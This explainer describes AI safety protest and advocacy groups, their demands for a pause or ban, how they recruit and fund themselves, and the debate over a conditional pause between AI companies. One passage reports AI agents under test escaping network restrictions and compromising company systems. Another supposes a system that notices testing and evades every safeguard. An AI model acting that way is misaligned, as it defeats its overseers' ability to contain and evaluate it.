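# Public campaigning for AI safety: protest, advocacy groups, and inside and outside strategies for influencing policy

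## What the groups want, and what inside and outside strategies are

Public campaigning for AI safety is the organised effort by citizens to make governments and companies restrain the development of advanced artificial intelligence. It took shape in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and now includes street marches, hunger strikes, media work, letters to legislators and lobbying by volunteers. Campaigners focus mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Many of them come from an older field of researchers and policy advisers who share their concerns but raise them privately with ministers and companies.

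### What they fear, and what a pause would stop

Most of these groups worry more about future AI systems than about those on sale today. The *FAQ* of PauseAI, the best-known group, argues that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, doesn't threaten human survival, and that most of its near successors probably won't either. But it argues that someone will eventually build a system that does, because companies keep building more powerful systems, competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, and nobody has solved the problem of making a superhuman system do what its makers intend. Campaigners call this existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They want a pause, which is a halt to training more capable frontier AI, and they usually propose it as an international agreement. People could keep using existing models, and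 developers could keep making narrow tools such as cancer-screening software. The pause would stop the next large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. Under the scheme that PauseAI (2024) published, an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve such runs, and inspectors would look for secret ones by tracking specialised chips, monitoring energy use and visiting data centres.

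Nobody knows how large the risk is. PauseAI cites estimates from AI safety researchers that range from 2% to 97% and average 30%. Among AI researchers in general, the median estimate it cites is 5%. It warns that both samples may be biased, in opposite directions, because people choose their field partly based on what they already believe about it.

Any proposal for a pause has to specify which AI systems it covers, which is awkward. In 2024 PauseAI set the limit at GPT-4. It wanted to ban general models that had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or were expected by their developers to surpass GPT-4's abilities, unless the developers could guarantee their safety. Companies have since gone far past that limit. The headline demand in PauseAI (2025) no longer mentions GPT-4 and refers instead to "the most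 powerful general AI systems", which PauseAI Global (2026) wants halted until binding international safety standards exist. The vaguer phrase will date less quickly, but a government would have to pick a number to enforce it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is one attempt to do so on paper. It proposes a Moratorium Threshold of computing power that no member state may exceed and a Danger Threshold tied to regulation by each state.

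PauseAI has also changed its position, or at least its emphasis, on whether one country should pause before others do. In its 2024 proposal, the group said that individual countries, and California in particular, "can and should" pause right away, though it admitted that none would keep up a pause alone for long. Two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, now say in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the group asks for a binding treaty and never for a unilateral pause. They have in mind the objection that if the West stopped, China would win.

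### How a second route opened in 2023

Until then the field had worked mostly out of public view. People who feared advanced AI took safety jobs at the companies building it, or went into government and think tanks. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, credits this approach with transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute, and requirements in the EU's AI Act for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. President Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act.

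In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, requesting a six-month halt to training models larger than GPT-4. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff stressed that the request was narrow and would allow AI research in general, and the use of products already on the market, to continue. No leading company paused, but the letter left behind a demand short enough for a protest sign.

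Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the Dutch city of Utrecht that May, according to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*. It began on a Discord server. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, had left Google on 1 May to warn about the technology, and on 5 May PauseAI announced its first protest, outside OpenAI. On 30 May people from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed a public statement that AI might cause extinction. PauseAI uses this sequence to counter the common suspicion that companies invented the extinction story to make their products sound powerful. The dates show that scientists and campaigners spoke first, but they show very little about the companies' motives, which PauseAI concedes it cannot know for certain.

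Holly Elmore, an American who had worked in animal advocacy, argued at length for public campaigning later that year. Elmore thought the field was quiet because insiders had learned to work privately when the public saw AI risk as science fiction, and had kept the habit after ChatGPT changed the public's mind. In an August 2023 poll, 76% of American adults said they worried about extinction from machine intelligence. Elmore argued that leaving those people unorganised meant using only half of the available methods. Elmore drew on animal advocacy, where food companies agree more readily to moderate welfare promises when a louder group is ready to campaign against them, and where radical demands make moderate ones look mild.

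Elmore also chose "pause" over "align AI" or "regulate AI" as the message because it is hard to misread and shifts the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show that a system is safe before building it. Campaigners would supply the aim and the visible support, and specialists would write the law. Elmore saw two dangers in this approach. A politician could adopt the slogan and turn everyone on the other side against it, though Elmore thought this would happen with or without campaigners. And if researchers kept improving their training methods while a pause limited computing power, the first big training run afterwards could produce a sudden jump in ability, but Elmore thought the time gained outweighed this danger. In *Holly Elmore*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Elmore describes founding PauseAI US after seeing, in the wake of the pause letter, a role that nobody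 was trying to fill. PauseAI US and PauseAI Global are separate organisations with different leaders.

### The main groups

The groups' goals differ more than the word "pause" suggests. PauseAI wants a pause that lasts until safeguards exist. Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, which it defines as smarter-than-human AI. It also deliberately breaks the law in pursuit of that ban. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its civil disobedience with that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil.

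Stop The AI Race, led by the activist Michael Trazzi, first directed its demands at AI companies. At its March 2026 march in San Francisco, it demanded that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to joining a global pause if the others did. By the summer, the group was also calling for an international agreement that would include China, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

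Two older organisations have hardened their positions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a six-month pause in 2023 and now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has studied the problem since the early 2000s, wants an international agreement to halt progress towards such systems. Abecassis, of MIRI's governance team, describes a draft agreement that would limit the scale of training and restrict some kinds of research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, their colleague Scher (2025) draws on past arms control treaties but acknowledges that checking compliance would be hard, partly because harmless and dangerous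 AI work can look alike. MIRI now addresses the public as well as publishing reports. Its two best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's website has a page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, for a march in Washington in support of a treaty ban.

Pull the Plug differs from the other groups. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. On its website, the group asks the UK government for citizens' assemblies, juries of ordinary people with expert advice, whose decisions on AI would be binding and might or might not include a pause. At its London march on 5 December 2026, the group demanded tighter regulation and a pause in building data centres, which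 is different from a pause in training, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026). Its members also interrupt industry events. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* notes that other AI campaigns have rejected this tactic.

The other three groups mostly try to influence officials and legislators. ControlAI briefs parliamentarians, mainly in Britain. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded as a youth group in 2020, promotes bills in the United States, including SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier AI developers. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, advises ministries and international bodies.

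| Group | Aim | Usual methods | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global and its national chapters | Treaty-based pause on the most powerful AI | Legal protests, letters, meetings with politicians | National governments and parliaments |
| PauseAI US | Treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe to proceed | Local volunteer groups, lobbying | US lawmakers |
| Stop AI | Permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | Non-violent civil disobedience | Governments and AI companies |
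| Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause by all major companies; international agreement | Marches to company offices | Heads of AI companies |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches, disruption of industry events | UK government and technology companies |
| ControlAI | Ban on superintelligence | Briefings, public campaigns | Legislators, first of all in the UK |
| MIRI | International halt to progress towards superintelligence | Draft agreements, research, a popular book | Governments of major powers |
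| Future of Life Institute | Prohibition of superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe | Open letters, polls, policy work | Governments and public opinion |
| Encode | Legal safeguards on AI | Sponsoring bills, youth organising | US state and federal legislators |
| CeSIA | International "red lines" and stronger safety rules | Private memos and advice, some public appeals | French executive, EU and UN bodies |

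### Inside and outside strategies

An inside strategy means working directly, and usually privately, with or within governments and AI companies to influence them. An outside strategy means putting public pressure on them through protest, media, petitions and organised voters.

Political scientists studied outside strategies long before anyone protested about AI. Ken Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998), a study of American interest groups, examines attempts to mobilise citizens to press policymakers. Kollman argues that this signals to politicians how much voters care about an issue and also makes more voters care. Both effects concern salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, as distinct from which side they take. Politicians can learn from a poll which side voters take, but salience is harder to judge. A campaign that takes time and effort from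 thousands of people is some evidence of it.

The distinction matters for AI because campaigners often quote polls. In FLI's own national survey, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, but the result doesn't show whether any of them would change their vote over it. PauseAI says the issue lacks a constituency, meaning an organised body of voters whom politicians expect to reward or punish them on it. Da Rui and Fournes write that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels and asked for more public support. This is one anecdote, from people who were raising money to supply that support, but it shows what an outside strategy is for. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a treaty and say their movement can help with three: a visible public mandate, political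 will in several major powers, and the capacity to act fast when an event creates an opportunity. They leave the other two, agreement among elites and a worked-out technical framework, mostly to experts and policy organisations.

Charbel, who co-founded CeSIA and has worked both inside and outside, suspects that a technical disagreement underlies the strategic one. Insiders tend to believe in layers of imperfect safeguards, such as evaluations, audits and incident reports. If three safeguards each miss one danger in ten and fail independently, all three miss together once in a thousand. Outsiders doubt that the failures would be independent. A system able to plan far ahead and notice when people are testing it might get past all three in the same way, bringing the combined figure back close to one in ten. People who trust the first calculation will be pleased to get one more reporting rule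 into an official text, while those who trust the second will want a halt. Charbel defends the layers because one of them might catch a system misbehaving, and that evidence would itself create political will.

Charbel also warns that "insider" and "outsider" combine several distinctions: whether people work within institutions or outside them, whether the public can see the work, whether it is aimed at the executive or the legislature, and whether it is practical or intellectual. When ControlAI briefs a British MP, that counts as inside strategy because it is direct work with a politician. But the MP is a legislator, one of 650, and ControlAI's staff write publicly about how many lawmakers they have briefed. Charbel thinks the plan is to brief enough MPs and build enough public pressure to force the government to act. A confidential memo to a minister's adviser is also inside work, but the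 public can't see it and it goes to the executive.

Inside and outside strategies overlap so much that informed people classify the same organisation differently. Da Rui and Fournes place ControlAI and MIRI among the reformers who work inside institutions. Charbel, writing about the limits of outsider work, had ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI in mind as typical outsiders. Da Rui and Fournes are looking at the briefings and draft policies, while Charbel is looking at the size of the demand and the publicity around it. The labels fit individual pieces of work better than whole organisations. For example, Charbel estimates that 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible, but also started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal.

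## How the groups recruit, organise and grow

Da Rui and Fournes report that about two hundred people apply to volunteer for PauseAI every month, more than the organisation as a whole can take in. Its plan for growth depends on turning some of those applicants into organisers who can train others.

### From first contact to running a group

A software developer described their route into PauseAI in a comment on da Rui and Fournes' essay. Podcasts had convinced the developer in 2025 that advanced AI was dangerous. In January 2026 they came across a recorded talk from PauseCon, PauseAI's training conference, and joined the group's server on the chat platform Discord. Other volunteers welcomed them and invited them to online meetings. In February they went to the second PauseCon, in Brussels, where they first met people in person who shared their worry. By March they had quit their job to volunteer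 full time.

PauseAI tries to make these steps routine. According to PauseAI's description of its structure, a member of the onboarding team contacts people after they sign up to suggest a way to contribute. PauseAI also holds welcome meetings and offers tasks that take from five minutes (sharing a post) to five days a week (developing strategy). In 2025 Ben and Severin used the PauseAI Discord to offer mock conversations, in which newcomers could practise explaining extinction risk, and group sessions for writing to MPs.

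Recruits usually go next to a local group, if there is one. In Germany, a full-time volunteer sets up new groups by planning the first event with people in the city, travelling there and helping them hand out flyers. Each new group then joins a monthly call with the others. Da Rui and Fournes call early growth "a bit of a random walk" because some groups collapsed when one or two people got busy or moved away. Because of this, the national chapter now keeps a group going if its leader leaves.

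Promising volunteers go to a PauseCon, an activism workshop. The first, in London in June 2025, trained around 60 people, according to *One Year of PauseAI UK* by Joseph Miller (2026), the director of PauseAI's British chapter. A later one in Brussels drew about 80 people from 15 countries. Within weeks, its attendees founded PauseAI Belgium and started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore lawsuits over government negligence. It's hard to know how much the training contributed, since people who cross Europe for an activism workshop are likely to start such projects anyway.

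Da Rui and Fournes call the whole method recursive organising. A chapter leader is supposed to teach others to do the work and help the best of them become leaders, an approach they trace to Ella Baker, who built parts of the American civil rights movement this way. A volunteer who helped found the Australian chapter reports spending about six hours on a first email to a politician and being "woeful" at the first meeting. New volunteers there now get sample emails, chosen by comparing the replies that different emails received, and can take an experienced colleague to meetings.

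The method compounds only if each organiser produces more than one successor before leaving, and those successors do the same. Da Rui and Fournes don't give that ratio, but they point to more than fifteen national groups and the French chapter, which has over a hundred paying members and launched ten local groups in about six months. The committed core is still small. In Britain, Miller counts about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who fairly reliably turn up when asked.

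### The research behind the method

PauseAI's idea that people join through other people comes from sociology. In 1980 David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared how people had joined a range of religious and political movements. In most of them, people usually joined through a friend, relative or acquaintance who already belonged. The Hare Krishna movement was an exception, since it recruited mainly strangers in public places.

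Doug McAdam's 1986 study was about Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that took mostly white Northern students to Mississippi to register Black voters. McAdam compared the application forms of students who went with those of students who withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who went had more ties to other participants and more experience of activism.

Freedom Summer volunteers risked beatings and death, and everyone McAdam studied had already applied. The study therefore better explains who follows through on a dangerous commitment than who first hears about a legal march in London. The software developer's story fits that reading, since first contact came through a video, and the developer met people before deciding to quit a job. Da Rui and Fournes similarly accept that broad publicity can spread small actions, but think a public stand that requires personal sacrifice takes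 repeated contact with several trusted people, a pattern the sociologist Damon Centola calls complex contagion.

Their third source is a 2014 book by the political scientist Hahrie Han, *How Organizations Develop Activists*. Han compared strong and weak local chapters of two American associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors, to learn why some chapters have far more active members than others. Mobilising, in Han's terms, means getting as many people as possible to take an action, such as signing a petition. Organising means building people's skills and relationships so that they take on responsibility and bring in others. The strongest chapters did both. Han measured how active members were, so the book supports PauseAI's view of how to get committed volunteers but doesn't show whether those volunteers change laws.

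PauseAI's targets for its chapters lean towards mobilising. Each month, it asks every chapter, whatever its size, to collect 20 signatures on its statement, hold a social event and carry out one campaign action. It also asks national chapters with more than 50 active members to bring in at least 20 sign-ups a month. Every quarter, chapters should hold a public protest and map their volunteers' personal networks. The mapping is the target closest to Snow's findings. The list has no target for the number of people trained to lead.

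A commenter from CeSIA pointed out that the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI have attracted far more public support than PauseAI for similar demands. Fournes, who has led PauseAI Global since December 2025, answered that both groups have much more money, and that signatures and newsletter subscriptions are only a shallow form of support, while PauseAI builds deeper commitment. That may be right, but PauseAI has little data to show it. Until it introduced an emailing tool in 2026, it could not track how many people took part in its campaigns.

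### Charter, brand licence and control of the message

A movement that grows rapidly through volunteers risks movement drift, in which other aims replace its original one. PauseAI tries to prevent this with a federation that has a fairly strong centre. About twenty people used to shape its direction, with different subsets of them at each meeting. Now three paid directors decide, and a board approves the strategy and budget. Experienced volunteers can argue with the directors through an advisory council, but once the directors have decided, everyone goes along with the decision, a principle PauseAI calls "disagree and commit".

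Under PauseAI Global's March 2026 charter, a new local group needs approval from its national chapter or the organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. To become a national chapter, a group signs a memorandum of understanding, appoints a national lead and a communications lead, and tries to meet monthly targets. If a chapter misses them for three months without explanation, the organising director gets in touch, and the chapter may revert to an informal community.

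Chapters choose most of their own activities, but each adopts the same mission statement, core values, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. A chapter may add to these documents but not contradict them. It uses the PauseAI name under a licence that PauseAI Global can revoke. PauseAI Global also wants control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, so that a breakaway group couldn't keep them, but it had not finished taking them over by mid-2026.

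PauseAI's local groups pass enquiries from regional media to their national chapter, which sends important ones to the communications director. Every member signs the *Code of Conduct*, under which penalties begin with an informal conversation and go on to formal warnings and behavioural agreements. The code promises an independent route for complaints about senior leaders, but the published text still lists the contact as "to be confirmed".

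None of this applies to PauseAI US, a separate organisation that had three employees in mid-2026. The shared name confuses even people who know the field. In *Best way to start a local group*, a former PauseAI volunteer who wanted to organise a group describes applying to PauseAI US by mistake, hearing nothing for over a month, and setting up a coffee meetup instead.

Later in 2026 PauseAI publicly broke with the leadership of PauseAI US, in a statement that circulated as *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. PauseAI objected to attacks on people's character, which it regards as contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, publicly condemns individuals who work for AI companies or defend them. According to one commenter's summary, she defends this approach partly because it helps the group grow, since angry confrontation is harder to ignore than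 polite criticism and brings in donations and recruits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI thought PauseAI had legitimate reasons to cut ties, and that in its position he would probably have changed the name to do so. Other commenters thought the principle itself was mistaken, because people need to judge character to know whom to trust. A federation that controls its message by withdrawing the right to use its brand cannot do this to an independent organisation that already uses it.

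### Money

The groups have done all this with very little money. PauseAI, excluding PauseAI US, spent less than $600,000 between its founding in 2023 and mid-2026. Fournes puts the Future of Life Institute's spending in 2024 alone at $17 million. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year, including staff. PauseAI has also given volunteers more than €40,000 in microgrants, and for 2026 it set out to raise €21,000 to pay ten people stipends of €175 a month.

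PauseAI Global had paid all of the British chapter's costs but could do so only until the end of June 2026, after which national chapters were to raise their own funds. It expected to run out of money itself in October. It asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to carry out its plans, or $3.5 million to expand on every front. Fournes, who was raising funds for their own project, put the chance of building a large and effective movement within two years at over 80% if resources grew tenfold.

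One commenter on the break with PauseAI US wrote that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a funder of AI safety work, had refused to fund PauseAI because the fund had blocked all grants for advocacy. Fournes soon reported a donation that would last another two months, moving the deadline to about December 2026. If that money ran out too, PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers. Its Australian chapter already doesn't depend on central funding. PauseAI UK held a march in London on 21 November, nearly five months after its central funding was due to end. The chapter had evidently survived, but the march isn't evidence of who is paying the staff or whether the central team can keep their jobs.

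### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI UK's case for funding rests partly on growth. Miller says that attendance at its protests has doubled approximately every seven months. If N₀ people attend at the start and attendance doubles every T months, the crowd after t months is

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T), which gives T = t / log₂(N/N₀).

About 20 people came to the protest in November 2023, and about 300 came to the march in February 2026, 27 months later. That fifteenfold increase is equivalent to attendance doubling about every 6.9 months.

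A sympathetic critic, whom Miller addresses as Michael, objected in a comment that PauseAI had organised the February march jointly with Pull the Plug, a group more concerned with AI's present harms. Miller had said the two groups were equally represented, so only about 150 people had come for a pause. Using 150 in the formula raises T to 9.3 months. Miller replied that 150 was a bit low, because many people had come for both groups, and that the total of 300 was itself highly uncertain. Transformer reported that Pull the Plug put attendance for the whole day, including the discussion afterwards, at 500.

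A doubling time can be calculated from any two points, whether or not growth was steady between them, and here it wasn't. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) put turnout at the London protest of May 2024 at about 20, no higher than six months earlier. If the calculation starts from that protest, the doubling time falls to 5.5 months. Turnout was unexpectedly low in February 2025, which Miller attributed to being busy and putting far less work into the protest. The explanation is plausible, but it means that attendance depends on organisers' hours as well as on public feeling. Miller agreed that nobody should take the specific figure of seven months seriously, and defended only the broader claim that protests were growing and the growth was speeding up.

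The November 2026 march provides a fairer test, because it took place after Miller had published the claim.

| | Starting from 300 marchers | Starting from 150 marchers |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 7 months | 9.3 months |
| Prediction for 21 November 2026 | about 700 | about 290 |
| One million marchers | end of 2032 | end of 2035 |

ETV Bharat reported roughly 1,000 people, as did a correspondent for the Russian news agency TASS in Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*. Two Turkish outlets gave only "hundreds", in News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. None of the four reports explains how the crowd was counted. If 1,000 is right, the crowd was about 40% larger than the seven-month rule predicts and more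 than three times as large as the slower curve predicts. A figure in the high hundreds would still fit the seven-month rule well.

The critic's objection about shared crowds is also weaker for this march, which the reports attribute to PauseAI UK alone. *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (News, 2026) reports that Pull the Plug drew hundreds to its own march two weeks later. So Miller's rule did well on its first real test, but that is only one test, and Miller had described the rule as very rough.

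### The million-person march

In one of Miller's two pictures of success, PauseAI UK has 10,000 dedicated volunteers (people who give five hours a month) who lobby on every AI question that comes before Parliament. Miller puts the chance of reaching this before AI transforms society at about 20% with current staff and funding, and around 50% with ten staff. Growing from today's core of about 20 to 10,000 would take nine doublings, or a little over five years at seven months each.

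In the other, more dramatic scenario, protests keep doubling until there is a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to alarm the public and governments but not catastrophic. PauseAI UK announces a march, its volunteers share the sign-up page, and a million people come to Westminster. The prime minister then commits to opening negotiations for a global pause.

Through doubling alone, growing from 300 people to a million would take nearly seven years (11.7 doublings). The critic pointed out that some forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human experts by early 2029, when the trend would have produced a march of only about 10,000 people. The warning shot would have to increase turnout a hundredfold to reach a million by then.

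Miller expects a jump because people differ in how much evidence they need before superhuman AI worries them. Miller pictures these thresholds as a bell curve, with more people passing theirs as AI improves. A frightening incident would push a great many past their threshold at once. They would then look for a group to join, and PauseAI hopes its recognisable name and high search ranking will make it the first one they find. Da Rui and Fournes add that many people hide their worry because they assume it is unpopular, so each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. They also borrow the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, meaning a sudden surge of participation that only an organisation already in place can use.

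The weak point in the bell curve argument is that worry is already common. In 2023, polls found most Americans concerned about extinction, but PauseAI could gather only about 20 people in London. Miller acknowledges that concern doesn't turn into action by itself, so the threshold that matters is the one for joining a protest, and nobody has measured how an incident would shift it. An incident in July 2026 offers slight evidence. AI agents under test at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the November count of 1,000 is right, the march that followed was 40% above trend. That is far less than a hundredfold increase, but the incident was also far milder than the one Miller has in mind, and other things may explain the extra marchers.

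The critic roughly estimated a 0.5 chance that the doubling continues, a 0.1 chance that a large enough warning shot occurs, and a 0.1 chance that the government acts because of the protest. The product is 0.005, or 0.5%. Miller objected that the last two are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after such a warning shot, and put the chance of the warning shot at 0.3. Multiplying the three is valid if the last figure already assumes that the warning shot and the march have happened, so the main disagreement is over whether 0.1 is far too low for that figure. Miller called that chance "fairly high" without giving a number. If it were 0.5, the result would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%, fifteen times the critic's figure.

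The critic would then discount the result further, because a million people might have marched without PauseAI and because Britain has limited power to bring about a treaty. Miller thinks a donor should ask only how much larger PauseAI's protests would be with paid organisers, since the group will exist in some form whether or not it gets money. Miller's evidence is that London has consistently had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023, though Miller says the comparison has "a million confounders".

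## Marches, hunger strikes and blockades aimed at AI companies

Executives and politicians notice more about a protest than its turnout. In *Social Movements, 1768–2004*, the sociologist Charles Tilly described four qualities that protesters try to display: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Sober behaviour and respected speakers suggest worthiness, and shared banners and chants suggest unity. Numbers are the size of the crowd or petition. People show commitment by giving up something they value, such as comfort, money or safety. Strength in one quality can partly make up for weakness in another, which matters for the AI safety movement because its protests seldom drew more than a few dozen people before 2026.

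### What each form of protest is for

Lawful marches are mainly a way to show how many people support a cause. A march takes an afternoon and carries little risk, so people will come who would never risk arrest. Organisers can also invite credible speakers. Rachael Kent, a King's College London lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, spoke at the London march of 28 February 2026. But a company can wait for a march to end. Michael Trazzi, who now leads Stop the AI Race, told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him for this reason. He thought people had to keep "coming every day" and be "actually annoying" to put pressure on a company.

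A hunger strike is strong evidence of commitment, since few people would starve themselves for a cause they doubted. But one person can hold a strike alone, so it doesn't show how many others agree. A company loses little by ignoring a striker unless reporters, employees or customers are watching.

A blockade disrupts a company directly, because staff can't use the door and the company has to call the police. The protesters risk arrest, which shows commitment, and a trial gives them another chance to make their case in public. But they may seem less worthy, since many people dislike lawbreaking whatever the cause. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, while blockades are Stop AI's best-known tactic.

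Groups also disagree about whether to pressure companies or governments. A handful of executives decide whether to start the next big training run, and they could cancel it without waiting for a legislature. Several have said publicly that the technology might be catastrophic, and protesters can quote those statements back to them. But a company that stops alone may just hand the lead to a rival, and only governments can bind every company at once.

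Protests against AI companies sometimes make demands of governments instead. Stop AI advertised a "Close OpenAI!" protest for July 2025 to demand that the US government shut the company down. A few weeks earlier, PauseAI, which mostly wants a treaty, had protested at Google DeepMind's London office over a problem the company could have fixed by itself. According to Shu (2025), in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, about 60 people protested there on 30 June because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without honouring earlier commitments on risk assessment.

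### From the first protests to the hunger strikes

The early protests were small but took place in many countries. In May 2023, PauseAI protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reported protests in thirteen countries, though the one in London drew only about 20 people.

Two men went on hunger strike in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge AI's existential risk and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he told Gazetteer SF, his "body was beginning to shut down" (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Trazzi fasted for a week outside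 Google DeepMind in London and asked only that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly commit to stopping the race if every other company also stopped.

Four months later, Hassabis came close to agreeing. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, to give regulation and society time to catch up. Hassabis answered, "I think so" (quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). The organisers took this as a success, and Stop The AI Race (2026) wrote "Public pressure works" in the invitation to its next march.

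The evidence for that is weak. Chang's question closely resembled Trazzi's demand, so the hunger strike may have helped spread the idea. But Hassabis said in the same answer that he was already on record about this, and that he had always dreamed of companies collaborating as artificial general intelligence came near. If so, the strike can't have given him the view, and at most it made someone more likely to ask him about it on stage.

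### The conditional pause

Trazzi's demand to Hassabis became the main demand of Stop the AI Race. The group asks the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to stop developing stronger models if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. Independent auditors would check compliance. Hindustan Times reported that during the pause, researchers who now work on expanding AI's abilities would move to narrower tools and safety work.

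The demand works well on a march because it answers the companies' usual excuse. Amodei had argued that he couldn't slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology nearly as fast. According to the organisers, he had also told the Davos audience that he would agree on a pause with Hassabis "right now" if coordination were possible. The marchers could therefore ask him to put in writing what he had already said. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired the demand's "elegance" and would not have joined a march against AI in general.

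The promise is also easy to make because it takes effect only if every major lab joins. A single refusal, in China or anywhere else, releases everyone, so a chief executive who expects one can sign without planning to change anything.

The wording is also ambiguous. If "does the same" means that the other companies have made the same promise, all of them must stop once the last one signs. If it means that the others have actually stopped, each company can keep training while it waits for the rest, and no company stops first. Someone would then have to set a common date for stopping. Trazzi seems to regard the promises as a first step towards that, since he told Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, that once everyone had agreed, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI".

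Whether promises would help depends on what the companies want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all stopped. In that case, a company would happily sign the pledge to get its rivals to stop, then carry on in secret. The executives, however, say they would rather stop if the others did, and race only for fear that the others won't. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which public promises help by reducing that fear. But a company in either position would say the same thing, so outsiders can't tell from the pledge which game the companies are playing and need a way to check.

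In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic explains why a pause in AI development would be hard to verify. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its chips and electricity have many innocent uses, and a company that secretly carried on would take the lead. Someone would also have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Countries have built inspection systems for other technologies, such as the intermediate-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap, but Anthropic notes that the infrastructure and trust took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank, calls the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control.

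*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, addresses part of this problem. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model failed. Other developers would hear about the failure and pause related work too, until the model met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme makes clear when a pause starts and ends, which the marchers' demand does not. It still relies on each company to test its own models honestly and report failures.

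### How the companies replied

In the same essay, Anthropic came as close as it has to making the pledge. It wrote that if systems existed to verify that others had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did so too. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, objected that expecting to do something isn't committing to it.

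ControlAI was harsher in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, which accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of using vague language to please worried audiences and investors at the same time. It points out that when CNN asked Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the essay, whether the company wanted the industry to slow or pause, he began by saying that it had built powerful technology and was "going to keep building it."

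ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence and can't see into the companies' motives, but it is right that Anthropic's sentence doesn't commit the company to anything. ControlAI also notes that two years earlier Amodei had called a pause the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position", which shows that the company's public position had changed. But Anthropic had also moved away from what the campaigners wanted. By Trazzi's account, it removed a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, shortly before the March 2026 march. The expectation it voiced after dropping that commitment depends on how everyone else acts.

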